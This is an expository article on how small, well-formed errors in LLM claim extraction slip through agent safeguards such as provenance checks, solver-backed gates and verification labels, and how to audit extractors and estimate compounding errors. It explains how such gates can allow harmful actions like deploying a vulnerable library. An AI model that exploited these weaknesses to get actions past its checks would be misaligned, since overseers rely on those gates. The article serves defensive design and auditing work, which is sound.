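# How errors in claim extraction spread through the safeguards of AI agents

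## How extracted claims enter an agent's safeguards

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, pursues a goal by choosing actions as well as writing text. Companies use agents in software engineering, customer service, healthcare and other fields. A bad plan in these settings can have irreversible effects, such as a misconfigured deployment or an unauthorised payment, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026). Developers therefore put safeguards between the model and the outside world.

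Many of these safeguards work from extracted claims rather than the documents and messages that the agent reads. An extracted claim is a short statement of fact that a model or program, called the extractor, writes from a longer text for other components to use. When an extracted claim is slightly wrong, every later check can work as designed and still let a harmful action through.

A model can reach the outside world only through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments, such as a file to write or a database query to make. Ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the model then requests another call or finishes. The natural place for a safeguard is between the request and its execution. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from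 Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents a safeguard that intercepts each proposed call at this point and compares it with the user's request, the tool's documentation and the session history. It can block the call and ask the user to confirm.

### Why the checks work on claims

A tool call is structured data, but the reasons for allowing it are mostly in free text. Whether an agent may deploy a program can depend on a security advisory, a company policy and an earlier message from the user. One option is to give all of that text to another LLM and ask it to decide. One study compared this approach with its own system, which looks for specific evidence behind the chosen tool, its parameters and the interpretation of the user's request. Averaged over 11 models, the plain LLM judge erred on 44.3% of the cases in which the agent had departed from the user's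 intent, while the structured system erred on 2.1%. On a second benchmark, the error rates were closer, at 32.4% and 18.7%. Both systems use LLMs, so the improvement comes from breaking the question into explicit parts.

Other designers want a stronger guarantee than any LLM can give, so they use a solver, a program that proves mathematically whether a set of rules holds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *FAVA* that solvers "cannot process raw natural language", so their system uses an LLM only as an extractor, turning task descriptions and logs into fields for intent, assets, actions, obligations and destinations. A fixed procedure then turns the fields into a graph, and the solver checks the graph against the security policy. Zhang and colleagues state that their formal guarantee begins only once the evidence is in the graph.

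Amazon's cloud division sells a safeguard that divides the work the same way. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, LLMs first translate text into variables, a step that "may contain errors", and a solver then checks the variables against the customer's rules. For example, an employee writes that she works full time and has been with the company for 18 months. The LLM translates this as "isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18", and the solver confirms that she qualifies for parental leave under a rule that requires more than 12 months. The proof is sound if the translation is right. If the LLM had written 8 instead of 18, the solver would have applied the rule correctly to the wrong number and found that she did not qualify.

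### From source text to action

An invented case makes the whole chain easier to follow. An agent is about to deploy a program that uses a certain software library. The program's lock file, the file that fixes which library versions a program uses, pins this library at 2.4.1. A security advisory lists all versions below 2.4.2 as vulnerable. The safeguard's rule is correct: deploy only if the installed version is 2.4.2 or later. The extractor, with both texts before it, writes "installed version: 2.4.2". (A simple parser could read a real lock file without any LLM. The case is useful because nobody can dispute the right answer.)

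The source text includes context such as which program each file belongs to and any conditions in the advisory, but extraction reduces it to a few fields. An extraction is faithful if the claim matches its source, whether or not the source is true. Anything the extractor leaves out is missing from every later step that does not return to the text. AWS gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late because of "a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the check may find the request valid. In the library case, the extractor instead put the advisory's number where the lock file's number belongs, so 2.4.1 no longer appears in the data passed to later steps.

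The system then attaches provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what it rests on. In FAVA, every field carries a pointer to the evidence behind it. The library claim gets a pointer to the lock file, and the pointer is genuine, since the extractor did read that file. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish derivation, where some process produced the claim from the source, from support, where the source justifies the claim. Derivation alone does not show that the process worked correctly. They also grade links by origin. The software may log a link as it happens, a person or model may infer it later, or the agent may declare it, as when it generates a citation. They consider declared links the weakest. Even if the software logged the pointer to the lock file, the version number could still be wrong.

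Provenance does help keep a claim unchanged as it passes between agents. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five stages, using the same small open model at each. When each stage received only the previous stage's text, the share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell from 74.7% after the first stage to 62.7% after the fifth. When each claim was passed along with its support status, source, evidence and history, the share stayed above 96%. But Cao and Dou deliberately chose claims for which the available evidence was insufficient, so they measured whether claims stayed the same, not whether they were correct, and a wrong version number would presumably be preserved just as well.

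Verification adds a verification status, a label that records whether a claim has passed a check and that should stay attached to the claim. The meaning of this status depends on what the check compared. A simple check confirms that the pointer leads to a real file from a trusted place, and the library claim passes. A more thorough check opens the file, finds 2.4.1 and rejects the claim. If both checks record a pass as "verified", later components cannot tell which one ran. The word can even appear when nothing was checked. Cao and Dou instructed each model to write a "verified summary", though the experiment included no verification.

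The last step is the gate, a check that allows, blocks or holds an action, or the storing of a claim, before it takes effect. It takes fields and labels as input and outputs a decision. FAVA's gate blocks an action if the solver finds a forbidden path, such as one from secret data to the open internet. It also blocks the action if the solver finds no such path but the extracted description of the task still looks risky or ambiguous. AWS's product only reports its findings, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so the customer's own application has to act as the gate. In the library case, the gate compares 2.4.2 with 2.4.2, the condition holds, and the tool call runs, so the vulnerable program goes live.

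A later audit may not recover what the chain has dropped. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) examines a detector that rereads an agent's whole record and recomputes the quantities that matter to a policy. If an earlier step deleted the relevant evidence from the record, no detector can find the violation. Even when the record is complete, the detector has to extract figures from documents again and can make errors, such as counting one loss twice because it appears under two claim numbers.

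### Four faults with the same outcome

The vulnerable program could have gone live for other reasons, and each would need a different repair.

| Fault | How it would look in the library case | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| False source | The lock file pins 2.4.2, but the program really contains 2.4.1. The extractor copies 2.4.2 correctly. | Inspect the program itself |
| Unfaithful extraction | The lock file pins 2.4.1. The extractor writes 2.4.2. | Compare the claim with the text |
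| Wrong provenance link | The extractor correctly reads 2.4.2 in another program's lock file. The system records this program's lock file as the source. | Log the link at the moment of reading |
| Wrong rule | The extractor correctly writes 2.4.1. The gate's rule accepts 2.4.1 and later. | Compare the rule with the advisory |

Here, unfaithful extraction and a wrong link leave the same record, a claim of 2.4.2 with a pointer to a file that pins 2.4.1. Opening the file exposes the mismatch in both cases, but an engineer can tell which part to fix only from a log of what the extractor read. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes the case where the claim is right but the link is wrong. A gate that relies on the link may then stop a safe action. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a method for tracing the parameters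 of an agent's actions back to their sources picked the wrong source in 63.5% of 266 cases. Tracing is hardest when the same value appears repeatedly in the agent's history, as version numbers tend to.

A wrong rule may come from an earlier extraction error. AWS customers can upload a handbook or manual, and the product extracts rules from it and produces a report that scores how faithfully they represent the document. If an extractor turned "below 2.4.2" in an advisory into "below 2.4.1", the gate will apply that mistake to every deployment until somebody rereads the advisory.

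The gate in the original case worked as designed. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, calls this a cascade error, meaning a step that is reasonable in itself but inherits a result that was already wrong. The benchmark tests for one by asking whether the step would be right if the inherited value were corrected. Here, if 2.4.1 were restored to the claim, the same gate would block the deployment.

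### Why a small error is worse than a malformed one

The deployment is a false pass, a gate's decision to allow what it should have stopped. A false block is a decision to stop what it should have allowed, as would happen if the extractor wrote 2.4.1 for a program that had 2.4.2. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. On one benchmark of 359 tasks, FAVA let through only 2 of the 303 cases that it should have stopped, but it also blocked 54 of the 56 harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues present this as a deliberate preference for security over usefulness. The low number of false passes reveals little about the quality of the extraction, since a gate that blocks nearly everything would have few false passes even with a poor extractor.

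If the extractor had written "version: see above" or left the field empty, a format check, which tests whether each field is present and of the right type, would have rejected the output. The system would then have tried again or stopped, causing a delay. But "2.4.2" passes any such check. It is a well-formed version number, the version exists, and the number occurs in the input. The size of the error also doesn't indicate the size of the harm. An output of "2.4.0" would have been just as wrong but harmless, because the gate blocks both 2.4.0 and 2.4.1.

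Such well-formed errors are common. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models fill in structured records from sources they were given. The models nearly always met the required format, but the best one got only 83.0% of the values in text exactly right. In one example, the source supports "country music artist" and the output reads "American country music artist". Some of the errors are harmless, such as "United States" where the answer key has "American". Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and newer models may well do better. In one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses PDF documents, 90% of outputs were valid in form but only 12.5% passed on content.

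### The safeguards that depend on extraction

Wang and colleagues' survey covers several families of safeguard that are open to this kind of error:

- Claim checks, such as FActScore, split a long answer into single facts and look for support for each one in a source.
- Information-flow controls, such as Fides, label data as confidential or untrusted and restrict where it may go, which becomes difficult once a model has summarised or reworded the data.
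- Argument-provenance checks, such as Agent-Sentry, trace the values in a sensitive tool call back to their origins.
- Rule gates, such as AgentSpec, test a proposed action against conditions that a developer has set.
- Memory safeguards, such as A-MemGuard, check and correct what an agent has stored for later sessions, often facts that a model extracted from earlier conversations.

Dantas and colleagues add formal verifiers, which translate a requirement into logic or a planning language and then try to prove that the agent's plan satisfies it.

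Safeguards in the same family can differ in their exposure to extraction errors. A hand-written rule that forbids one command needs no extractor, because the command is already a field in the tool call. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a more exposed gate, GuardAgent, which translates safety requests in ordinary language into executable checks.

Estimates of how well models perform such translations differ widely. On one benchmark in Dantas and colleagues' review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning, although the reviewers give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the paper behind the AWS product, reports soundness above 99%, which roughly measures how rarely the system approves text that it should not. The benchmark counts correct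 translations, but a cautious system can reach high soundness by withholding approval whenever its translations disagree, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

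## Measuring the errors a claim extractor makes

Published accuracy figures vary so much between tasks that a designer has to measure an extractor on the kind of text it will handle. The designer also needs separate rates for different kinds of error, because a check that catches one kind can miss another. The table shows seven kinds, using invented texts about the software library from the deployment case.

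| Kind of error | Source text | Extracted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Versions below 2.4.2 are vulnerable, and so is 3.0.0. | Versions below 2.4.2 are vulnerable. |
| Addition | Version 2.4.2 fixes the flaw. | Version 2.4.2 fixes the flaw and needs no restart. |
| Altered number or name | This program uses 2.4.1. | This program uses 2.4.7. |
| Value attached to the wrong thing | This program uses 2.4.1. The fix came in 2.4.2. | This program uses 2.4.2. |
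| Lost qualifier | Version 2.4.2 may fix the flaw. | Version 2.4.2 fixes the flaw. |
| Lost context | Under the heading "Windows": Version 2.4.1 is safe. | Version 2.4.1 is safe. |
| Silent correction | A misprint in an advisory: Versions above 2.4.2 are vulnerable. | Versions below 2.4.2 are vulnerable. |

In the deployment case, the extractor attached a value to the wrong thing. A program that only checks whether the extracted number appears in the source would reject 2.4.7 but accept 2.4.2. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of detecting unsupported statements, gives instructions for writing test texts that invite this mistake. In one example, a bank expands its equities desk in London and opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A careless summary says the bank is expanding both businesses in both cities, although every word comes from the source. Later checks have trouble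 repairing such errors. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a verifier could reject bad combinations of correctly extracted passages, but it could not reconstruct a person, object or property that the extractor had missed.

Lost qualifiers seem to be common when a model rewords a text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. As judged by gpt-5.4-mini, the share of paraphrases that changed the expressed certainty ranged from 37.5% for gpt-5.4-nano to 64.0% for Llama 3.3 (70B). Across their rewriting tasks, most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased it as the cause. These rates are rough, since human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was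 more certain.

### Auditing an extractor

An audit starts with a sample of the texts the agent will handle in use. The sample should include difficult texts, such as advisories with exceptions or files that list several programs. The number of separate texts matters as much as the number of claims, because errors tend to cluster in difficult documents. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found 409 faithful and 397 understandable on their own. They also noticed three missing claims. But all 410 claims came from 15 model responses. Even if an auditor finds no errors in 300 independent claims, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

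The auditor then writes reference claims, the claims a perfect extractor would produce, before looking at the real output. Two people should do this separately and settle their differences, preferably after some practice. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three annotators marked which sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.44 on their first practice attempt and 0.72 on the main set of answers.

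Sometimes code can produce the reference answers for measuring an extractor's errors. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) used data that existed both as structured records and as ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 extracted values from the prose, a short program read the same values from the records, and the two agreed in 93.08% of 43,200 cases. A safeguard designer could similarly use a parser to produce reference answers from lock files.

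The auditor then compares the extracted claims with the reference claims field by field, checking the program, library, version and condition. The auditor marks each reference claim as correct, wrong or missing, and records the kind of error for each wrong one. Any extracted claim with no matching reference claim also needs checking, since the extractor may have added it. Two figures summarise the result. Precision is the share of extracted claims that are right, and recall is the share of reference claims that the extractor found.

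Precision alone can mislead because it doesn't measure how many claims an extractor misses. In *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, three extractors had nearly the same precision, between 0.87 and 0.89, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Their recall ranged from 0.54 for a system called Fenice to 0.76 for a Gemma model. A safeguard using Fenice would have missed nearly half of the reference claims. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tests the scoring method by planting a known number of errors in correct claims and checking whether the score falls in proportion.

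### Why similarity scores miss version errors

An auditor with thousands of claims to compare may prefer to have software score how similar each one is to its reference, but this fails for version numbers. A common string score counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. "2.4.1" and "2.4.2" differ in one character out of five, so they score 0.80. In the sentence "The installed version of the library is 2.4.1", the same change scores 0.98. A correct but reworded claim, such as "This program has library version 2.4.1", scores far lower. Any threshold loose enough to accept ordinary rewording will also accept the wrong version, which matters here because the gate allows one version and blocks the other.

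Scores based on meaning do little better. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is meant to measure how close the texts are in meaning. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 such models could tell texts apart by their numerical details. Their accuracy averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%, and was no better than guessing on four-digit integers. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity scores from 19 of 24 models depended more on how numbers were spelled than on their values. These scores can also miss a negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a similarity of 0.96 under the embedding model SONAR, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

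A cosine threshold that works for one model may not suit another. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared models on the same sentence pairs and found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

Similarity scores are useful for recognising harmless rewording. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses embeddings because word-overlap scores penalise changes such as "big" for "large". It also checks separately that every date, number and name in a sentence survives in at least one extracted claim, because losing one can reverse a verdict. In the deployment case, this check would detect that 2.4.1 had disappeared, but not that an extractor had swapped the versions of two programs, because both numbers would still be present. The auditor should therefore standardise the notation, so that "v2.4.1" and "2.4.1" match, and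 then require each field to match exactly.

Lists of vulnerable versions also need exact matching, because a list that is 90% right may lack the one version that the agent is about to deploy. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) tested tools that work out which versions of a program a flaw affects. The best tool got the complete list right for fewer than half of the vulnerabilities, though the tools scored better on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap. The same scoring problem applies to claim extractors, although these tools do not extract claims from text.

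### Weighting errors by their consequences

Exact matching counts every error equally, so the last step of the audit is to find out which errors matter. Where a gate uses the claims, the auditor can run the gate twice on each sampled case, once with the reference claim and once with the extracted one. (Researchers call this oracle substitution.) If the decision changes, the auditor records a false pass or a false block.

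Suppose two extractors each produce 500 claims. Extractor A makes ten errors, which lead to four false blocks and one false pass. Extractor B makes four errors, but three of them lead to false passes. If the operator counts a false pass as 20 times as bad as a false block, A's errors have a weighted total of 24 and B's have a total of 60, so B is the worse choice even though it is more accurate. The weights depend on the gate, so the auditor has to repeat this step when its rules change.

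When a claim goes to a human reader or another model, there may be no single decision to rerun. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) rates claims from 1 to 5 by how much repair they need. A claim rated 1 needs no change, and one rated 2 has lost a detail that hardly matters. A claim rated 3 lacks an important condition, but its main point survives once someone adds it. A claim rated 4 needs recasting because it leaves out or understates major counter-evidence, and one rated 5 must be replaced. The scale covers omissions and overstatement rather than wrong numbers, so it supplements the comparison of fields.

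### How Claimify extracts and scores claims

Many safeguards handle free text that has no obvious fields, and there the auditor needs other measures. Metropolitansky and Larson, both at Microsoft Research, proposed three, along with an extractor called Claimify. It takes a question and an LLM's answer, and it works in four stages:

1. **Sentence splitting.** An ordinary program splits the answer into sentences and supplies each one with its neighbours as context.
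2. **Selection.** An LLM decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the figure and drops the adjective.
3. **Disambiguation.** The LLM looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. If readers would probably agree on one meaning given the context, the LLM rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.
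4. **Decomposition.** The LLM splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. It puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can tell it from what the sentence itself contains.

Claimify runs the selection and disambiguation stages three times each, and a sentence goes forward only if at least two runs succeed.

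Claimify's design suits fact-checking better than it suits gates. Its selection step drops advice and speculation because nobody can verify them. Security advisories are full of both, such as the advice to "upgrade to 2.4.2" and the speculation that "attackers could gain access." A designer using Claimify in a safeguard would have to change the selection rule, or the most important instructions may never reach the gate.

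The simplest of the three measures is entailment, which is whether a claim must be true if the source text is true. An LLM judges this. Metropolitansky and Larson compared its judgements with their own labels on 80 claims and found five disagreements. In three of them, the LLM had accepted a claim that the text did not support. One such claim described the Curiosity rover as NASA's, which is true but was not in the text. An LLM can easily overlook an addition that matches what it learned in training.

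Coverage penalises an extractor for omitting verifiable information and for including unverifiable information. An LLM breaks each sentence into small pieces of information, labels each as verifiable or not, and checks which ones appear in the extracted claims. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", an extractor should keep the two numbers and drop "iconic". One that writes "numerous stars and stripes" gets no credit for either number.

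The third measure tests whether a claim can stand alone. An LLM writes a second version of the claim with the missing context added, and the system searches the web for evidence on both versions. Missing context counts against the extractor if it changes the verdict or if the evidence is about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a different Miller who designs buildings could support the extracted claim, "Miller has been described as an architect".

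They tested Claimify and several other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The table compares Claimify with VeriScore, an extractor that does everything in a single prompt. The coverage column gives the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaged over verifiable and unverifiable pieces. The results in the last column are based on Bing searches.

| Model doing the extraction | Extractor | Entailed claims | Coverage | Claims that stand alone |
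|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Claimify | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | VeriScore | 99.2% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| mistral-large-2411 | Claimify | 95.4% | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| mistral-large-2411 | VeriScore | 80.2% | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claimify | 97.1% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | VeriScore | 98.1% | 76.6% | 79.3% |

With gpt-4o, almost all of VeriScore's claims were faithful, but it captured only 56.1% of the verifiable pieces of information, compared with 87.6% for Claimify. VeriScore's entailment score was 19 points lower with Mistral's model. Scores therefore depend on both the extractor and the model it runs on, so a designer who changes the model has to repeat the audit. The three models tested date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

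Claimify's coverage score is also somewhat too high, because Metropolitansky and Larson left out the sentences that the disambiguation stage discarded (3.2% with gpt-4o). For a gate, those sentences are omissions too. Still, the stage seems worth having, since coverage fell to 75.9% without it. Coverage fell to 54.4% without the selection stage, mostly because the extractor then kept so much unverifiable material.

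### When splitting text helps the verdict

Good claims are only a means to a good decision, and splitting a text into claims can make the decision worse. Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases in which a fact-checking system judged a whole text correctly but went wrong after splitting it. They found four types of error:

- **Omitted context.** One text linked the French government's cancellation of 183 visas to a foreign leader's criticism. The claims kept the cancellation and lost the cause.
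- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium became "The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch", which no longer identifies the bacterium.
- **Over-decomposition.** A short answer about a fighter aircraft turned into a long list, including "I am an AI language model."
- **Altered meaning.** A false text credited two Filipino national figures with founding the World Bank. The extractor wrote that they did not found it.

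GPT-4o then labelled the errors in a larger set, and it agreed with human judgement on 83% of a sample of 100. Hu and colleagues chart the frequencies without giving exact figures, but their charts show that over-decomposition was common throughout. It was much more common with FActScore's prompt, which is designed to extract the smallest possible facts. VeriScore's prompt, which is designed to extract verifiable facts, more often left out context. FActScore's prompt also produced more ambiguity and altered meaning when the input was already a single short claim than on longer texts.

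Hu and colleagues tested how splitting affected the verdict by having GPT-4o-mini split texts into claims with three different prompts. The system searched for evidence on each claim, a verifier scored the claims, and a formula combined the scores into one verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

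| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

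On single claims, splitting mostly helped AlignScore, the weaker verifier, and always hurt MiniCheck. On the longer ChatGPT answers, two of the three prompts helped MiniCheck slightly. Results were broadly similar with Llama-3.1-8B as the extractor.

Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(whole) be the verifier's accuracy on the whole text and A(split) its accuracy on the simpler claims. Let e be the chance that one search for evidence goes wrong, and E the combined chance of error from the splitting and all the searches. The benefit of splitting is then:

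A(split) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Invented numbers show how the sign can change. Suppose e is 0.02 and E is 0.08. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 on simpler claims gains about 10 points (0.69 − 0.59), while a strong verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.93 loses slightly (0.86 − 0.88). Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms separately, so the formula explains their results but can't predict the outcome for a new system.

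They tested the idea by varying the length of the input. For texts of one sentence, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims and fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. Having the model review its own split against the list of error types also helped. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier on the ChatGPT answers, this raised the result for FActScore's prompt from 57.9% to 67.0%.

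*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a statement into smaller claims helped only when each claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. Otherwise, splitting had no effect or did some harm. Splitting too little is also risky. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), verifiers sometimes accepted an unsplit statement because the evidence supported part of it. A gate should probably check the smallest statements that still include their own conditions. For example, "Version 2.4.1 is vulnerable if remote login is on" should stay in one piece.

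### Copying without correcting

In the World Bank example, the original text was false but the extracted claims were true. This is the most deceptive error in the taxonomy, because a verifier would find support for the claims and could approve the false text. The same thing can happen with an agent's plan. Suppose an agent writes "2.4.1 has the fix, so I will deploy 2.4.1", and the extractor, which has also seen the advisory, records "2.4.2 has the fix". The verifier confirms that claim against the advisory, and the agent deploys 2.4.1, which lacks the fix.

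*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses an extraction prompt designed to prevent this. Its system, HallDetect, compares an LLM's answer with a source document. The prompt tells the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory", and forbids outside knowledge, rephrasing and interpretation. The extractor receives only the answer, so it can't take a correction from the source document. A separate, much smaller model then looks for the passage that best supports each claim and the one that most strongly contradicts it. HallDetect flags the whole answer if, for any claim, the contradiction is at least as strong as the support.

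On a set of news summaries, HallDetect reached F1 scores of 0.734 with Llama-3.1-8B as the extractor, 0.762 with Mistral-7B and 0.771 with Gemma-2-9B, all compressed to 4 bits. It caught at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Oukelmoun and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary extraction prompt, so these scores do not show how much the copying instruction contributes.

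An instruction may not be enough. Belem and colleagues found that prompts reduced changes in certainty without eliminating them. Models also correct text without being asked. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues scrambled some of the words in page images and asked models to extract all the text. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words to their normal spelling, Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.35%, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents, restored 58.63%. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), models reading historical documents corrected some spelling mistakes and left others alone, so a few faithful copies are weak evidence that a model will copy other errors faithfully.

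An extractor could plausibly also replace an unusual version number with a familiar one. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that at least nine of ten models favoured the same vulnerable versions of several popular libraries when they wrote code, though it did not test extraction. An audit should therefore include texts with deliberately odd or wrong values and count how many the extractor leaves unchanged.

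Strict copying can leave a claim unclear out of context. "It is vulnerable", for example, can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to, and Oukelmoun and colleagues name lost references of this kind as their system's main bottleneck. Claimify's rewriting solves that problem but gives the model more chances to change something. A designer can combine the two approaches by storing the exact words from the source next to the interpreted fields. Ordinary code can then check that the quotation occurs in the source and that the version number in the field matches the one in the quotation. The code that cleans the output needs checking too. HallDetect strips leading digits from each extracted line to remove list numbering, so a claim that begins with "2.4.1" could lose part of its version number.

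## Estimating how errors compound from stage to stage

An audit gives the error rate of one extractor, but a safeguard has several stages, and its designer needs to know how often errors in those stages lead to a wrong decision. The simplest estimate is the product rule, which multiplies the stages' success rates. If five stages each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). The rule also applies to multiple claims from one stage. If an action depends on twelve claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, all twelve are right about 78% of the time (0.98¹²).

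The product rule assumes that stages fail independently, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. It also assumes that the final result is right only when every stage is right. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limits that hold without independence. If five stages each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all five succeed ranges from 75%, when no two stages ever fail on the same input, to 95%, when they all fail on the same inputs. The product rule's estimate of 77% is near the bottom of that range.

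*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that multiplying the stages' success rates gives the exact overall success rate, even for dependent stages, if each rate is measured only on cases in which every earlier stage succeeded. Average rates give an approximation. Multiplying the confidence that a model reports for each step adds another error, since that confidence can be higher or lower than the model's actual success rate. The two errors can cancel out, so a prediction may match the outcome by luck.

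Scores from repeated attempts are especially misleading. Suppose two stages each succeed 90% of the time, and a benchmark gives each stage three tries and passes it if any try succeeds. Each stage scores 99.9%, so the product rule predicts that the chain will fail in 0.2% of cases. But both stages must succeed in the same run, so the chain, given three runs, fails in 0.7% of cases, more than three times as often. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the product is always too high in this situation. It also offers a simple measure of how well the rule fits a real chain, which is the accuracy of the whole chain divided by the product of the separate accuracies. A ratio below 1 means the chain does worse than the rule predicts.

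### Errors cluster on hard inputs

The product rule sometimes fits well. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models assessed medical trials by answering linked questions, ten of which had to be consistent with earlier answers. The table compares the rule's predictions with the results.

| Model | Consistent on one question | Predicted for all ten | Observed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
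| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.18% | 2.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.83% | 11.90% | 8.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88% | 89.35% | 88.99% |

The ratio is almost 1 for Gemini and 0.74 for Qwen. Part of the shortfall may come from using one average rate for all ten questions, which understates the effect of a weak stage. For example, two independent stages with success rates of 100% and 80% succeed together 80% of the time, but using their average of 90% for both would give 81%.

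When stages fail on the same inputs, the result shifts in the other direction. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (Rayner, Carter and colleagues, 1994) tested the product rule on a system that translated spoken English into Swedish. The researchers split the work into four stages and ran 1,001 utterances through them. When a stage failed, they supplied the right output where they could and let the system continue. This showed how the later stages would have handled inputs that an earlier stage had got wrong.

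The grammar stage failed on 10.5% of correctly recognised utterances and 36.3% of misrecognised ones, even when given the correct transcript. Utterances that were hard to recognise were also hard to analyse, so the failures overlapped. The product rule predicted that the whole system would fail on 53.5% of utterances, but it failed on only 46.2%, a ratio of 1.16. Sentence length doesn't explain the overlap, because the gap was just as wide for utterances of ten words or fewer. Rayner and colleagues think a likelier cause is that developers had trained and tuned all the stages on similar data, so an unusual sentence caused trouble at every stage.

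A translation system benefits when its stages fail on the same inputs, because fewer inputs fail in total. The same overlap can weaken a safeguard. A check is useful only if it works on the inputs that the extractor gets wrong, and those may also be the hardest inputs to check.

### Later stages can hide, repair or amplify an error

The product rule counts every error as a failure, but a later stage can mask an error, as the gate does when the extractor misreads 2.4.1 as 2.4.0. A later stage can repair an error, for instance by reopening the lock file and restoring the right number. It can also amplify an error, as when an agent uses the wrong version number to choose three other libraries.

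*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a stage followed by an imperfect check. Let p be the share of claims that the extractor gets right. The check flags a share c of the wrong claims and repairs a share r of those it flags. It also flags a share f of the right claims by mistake, and a share b of those false alarms end in a "correction" that spoils the claim. The share of right claims after the check is:

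p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

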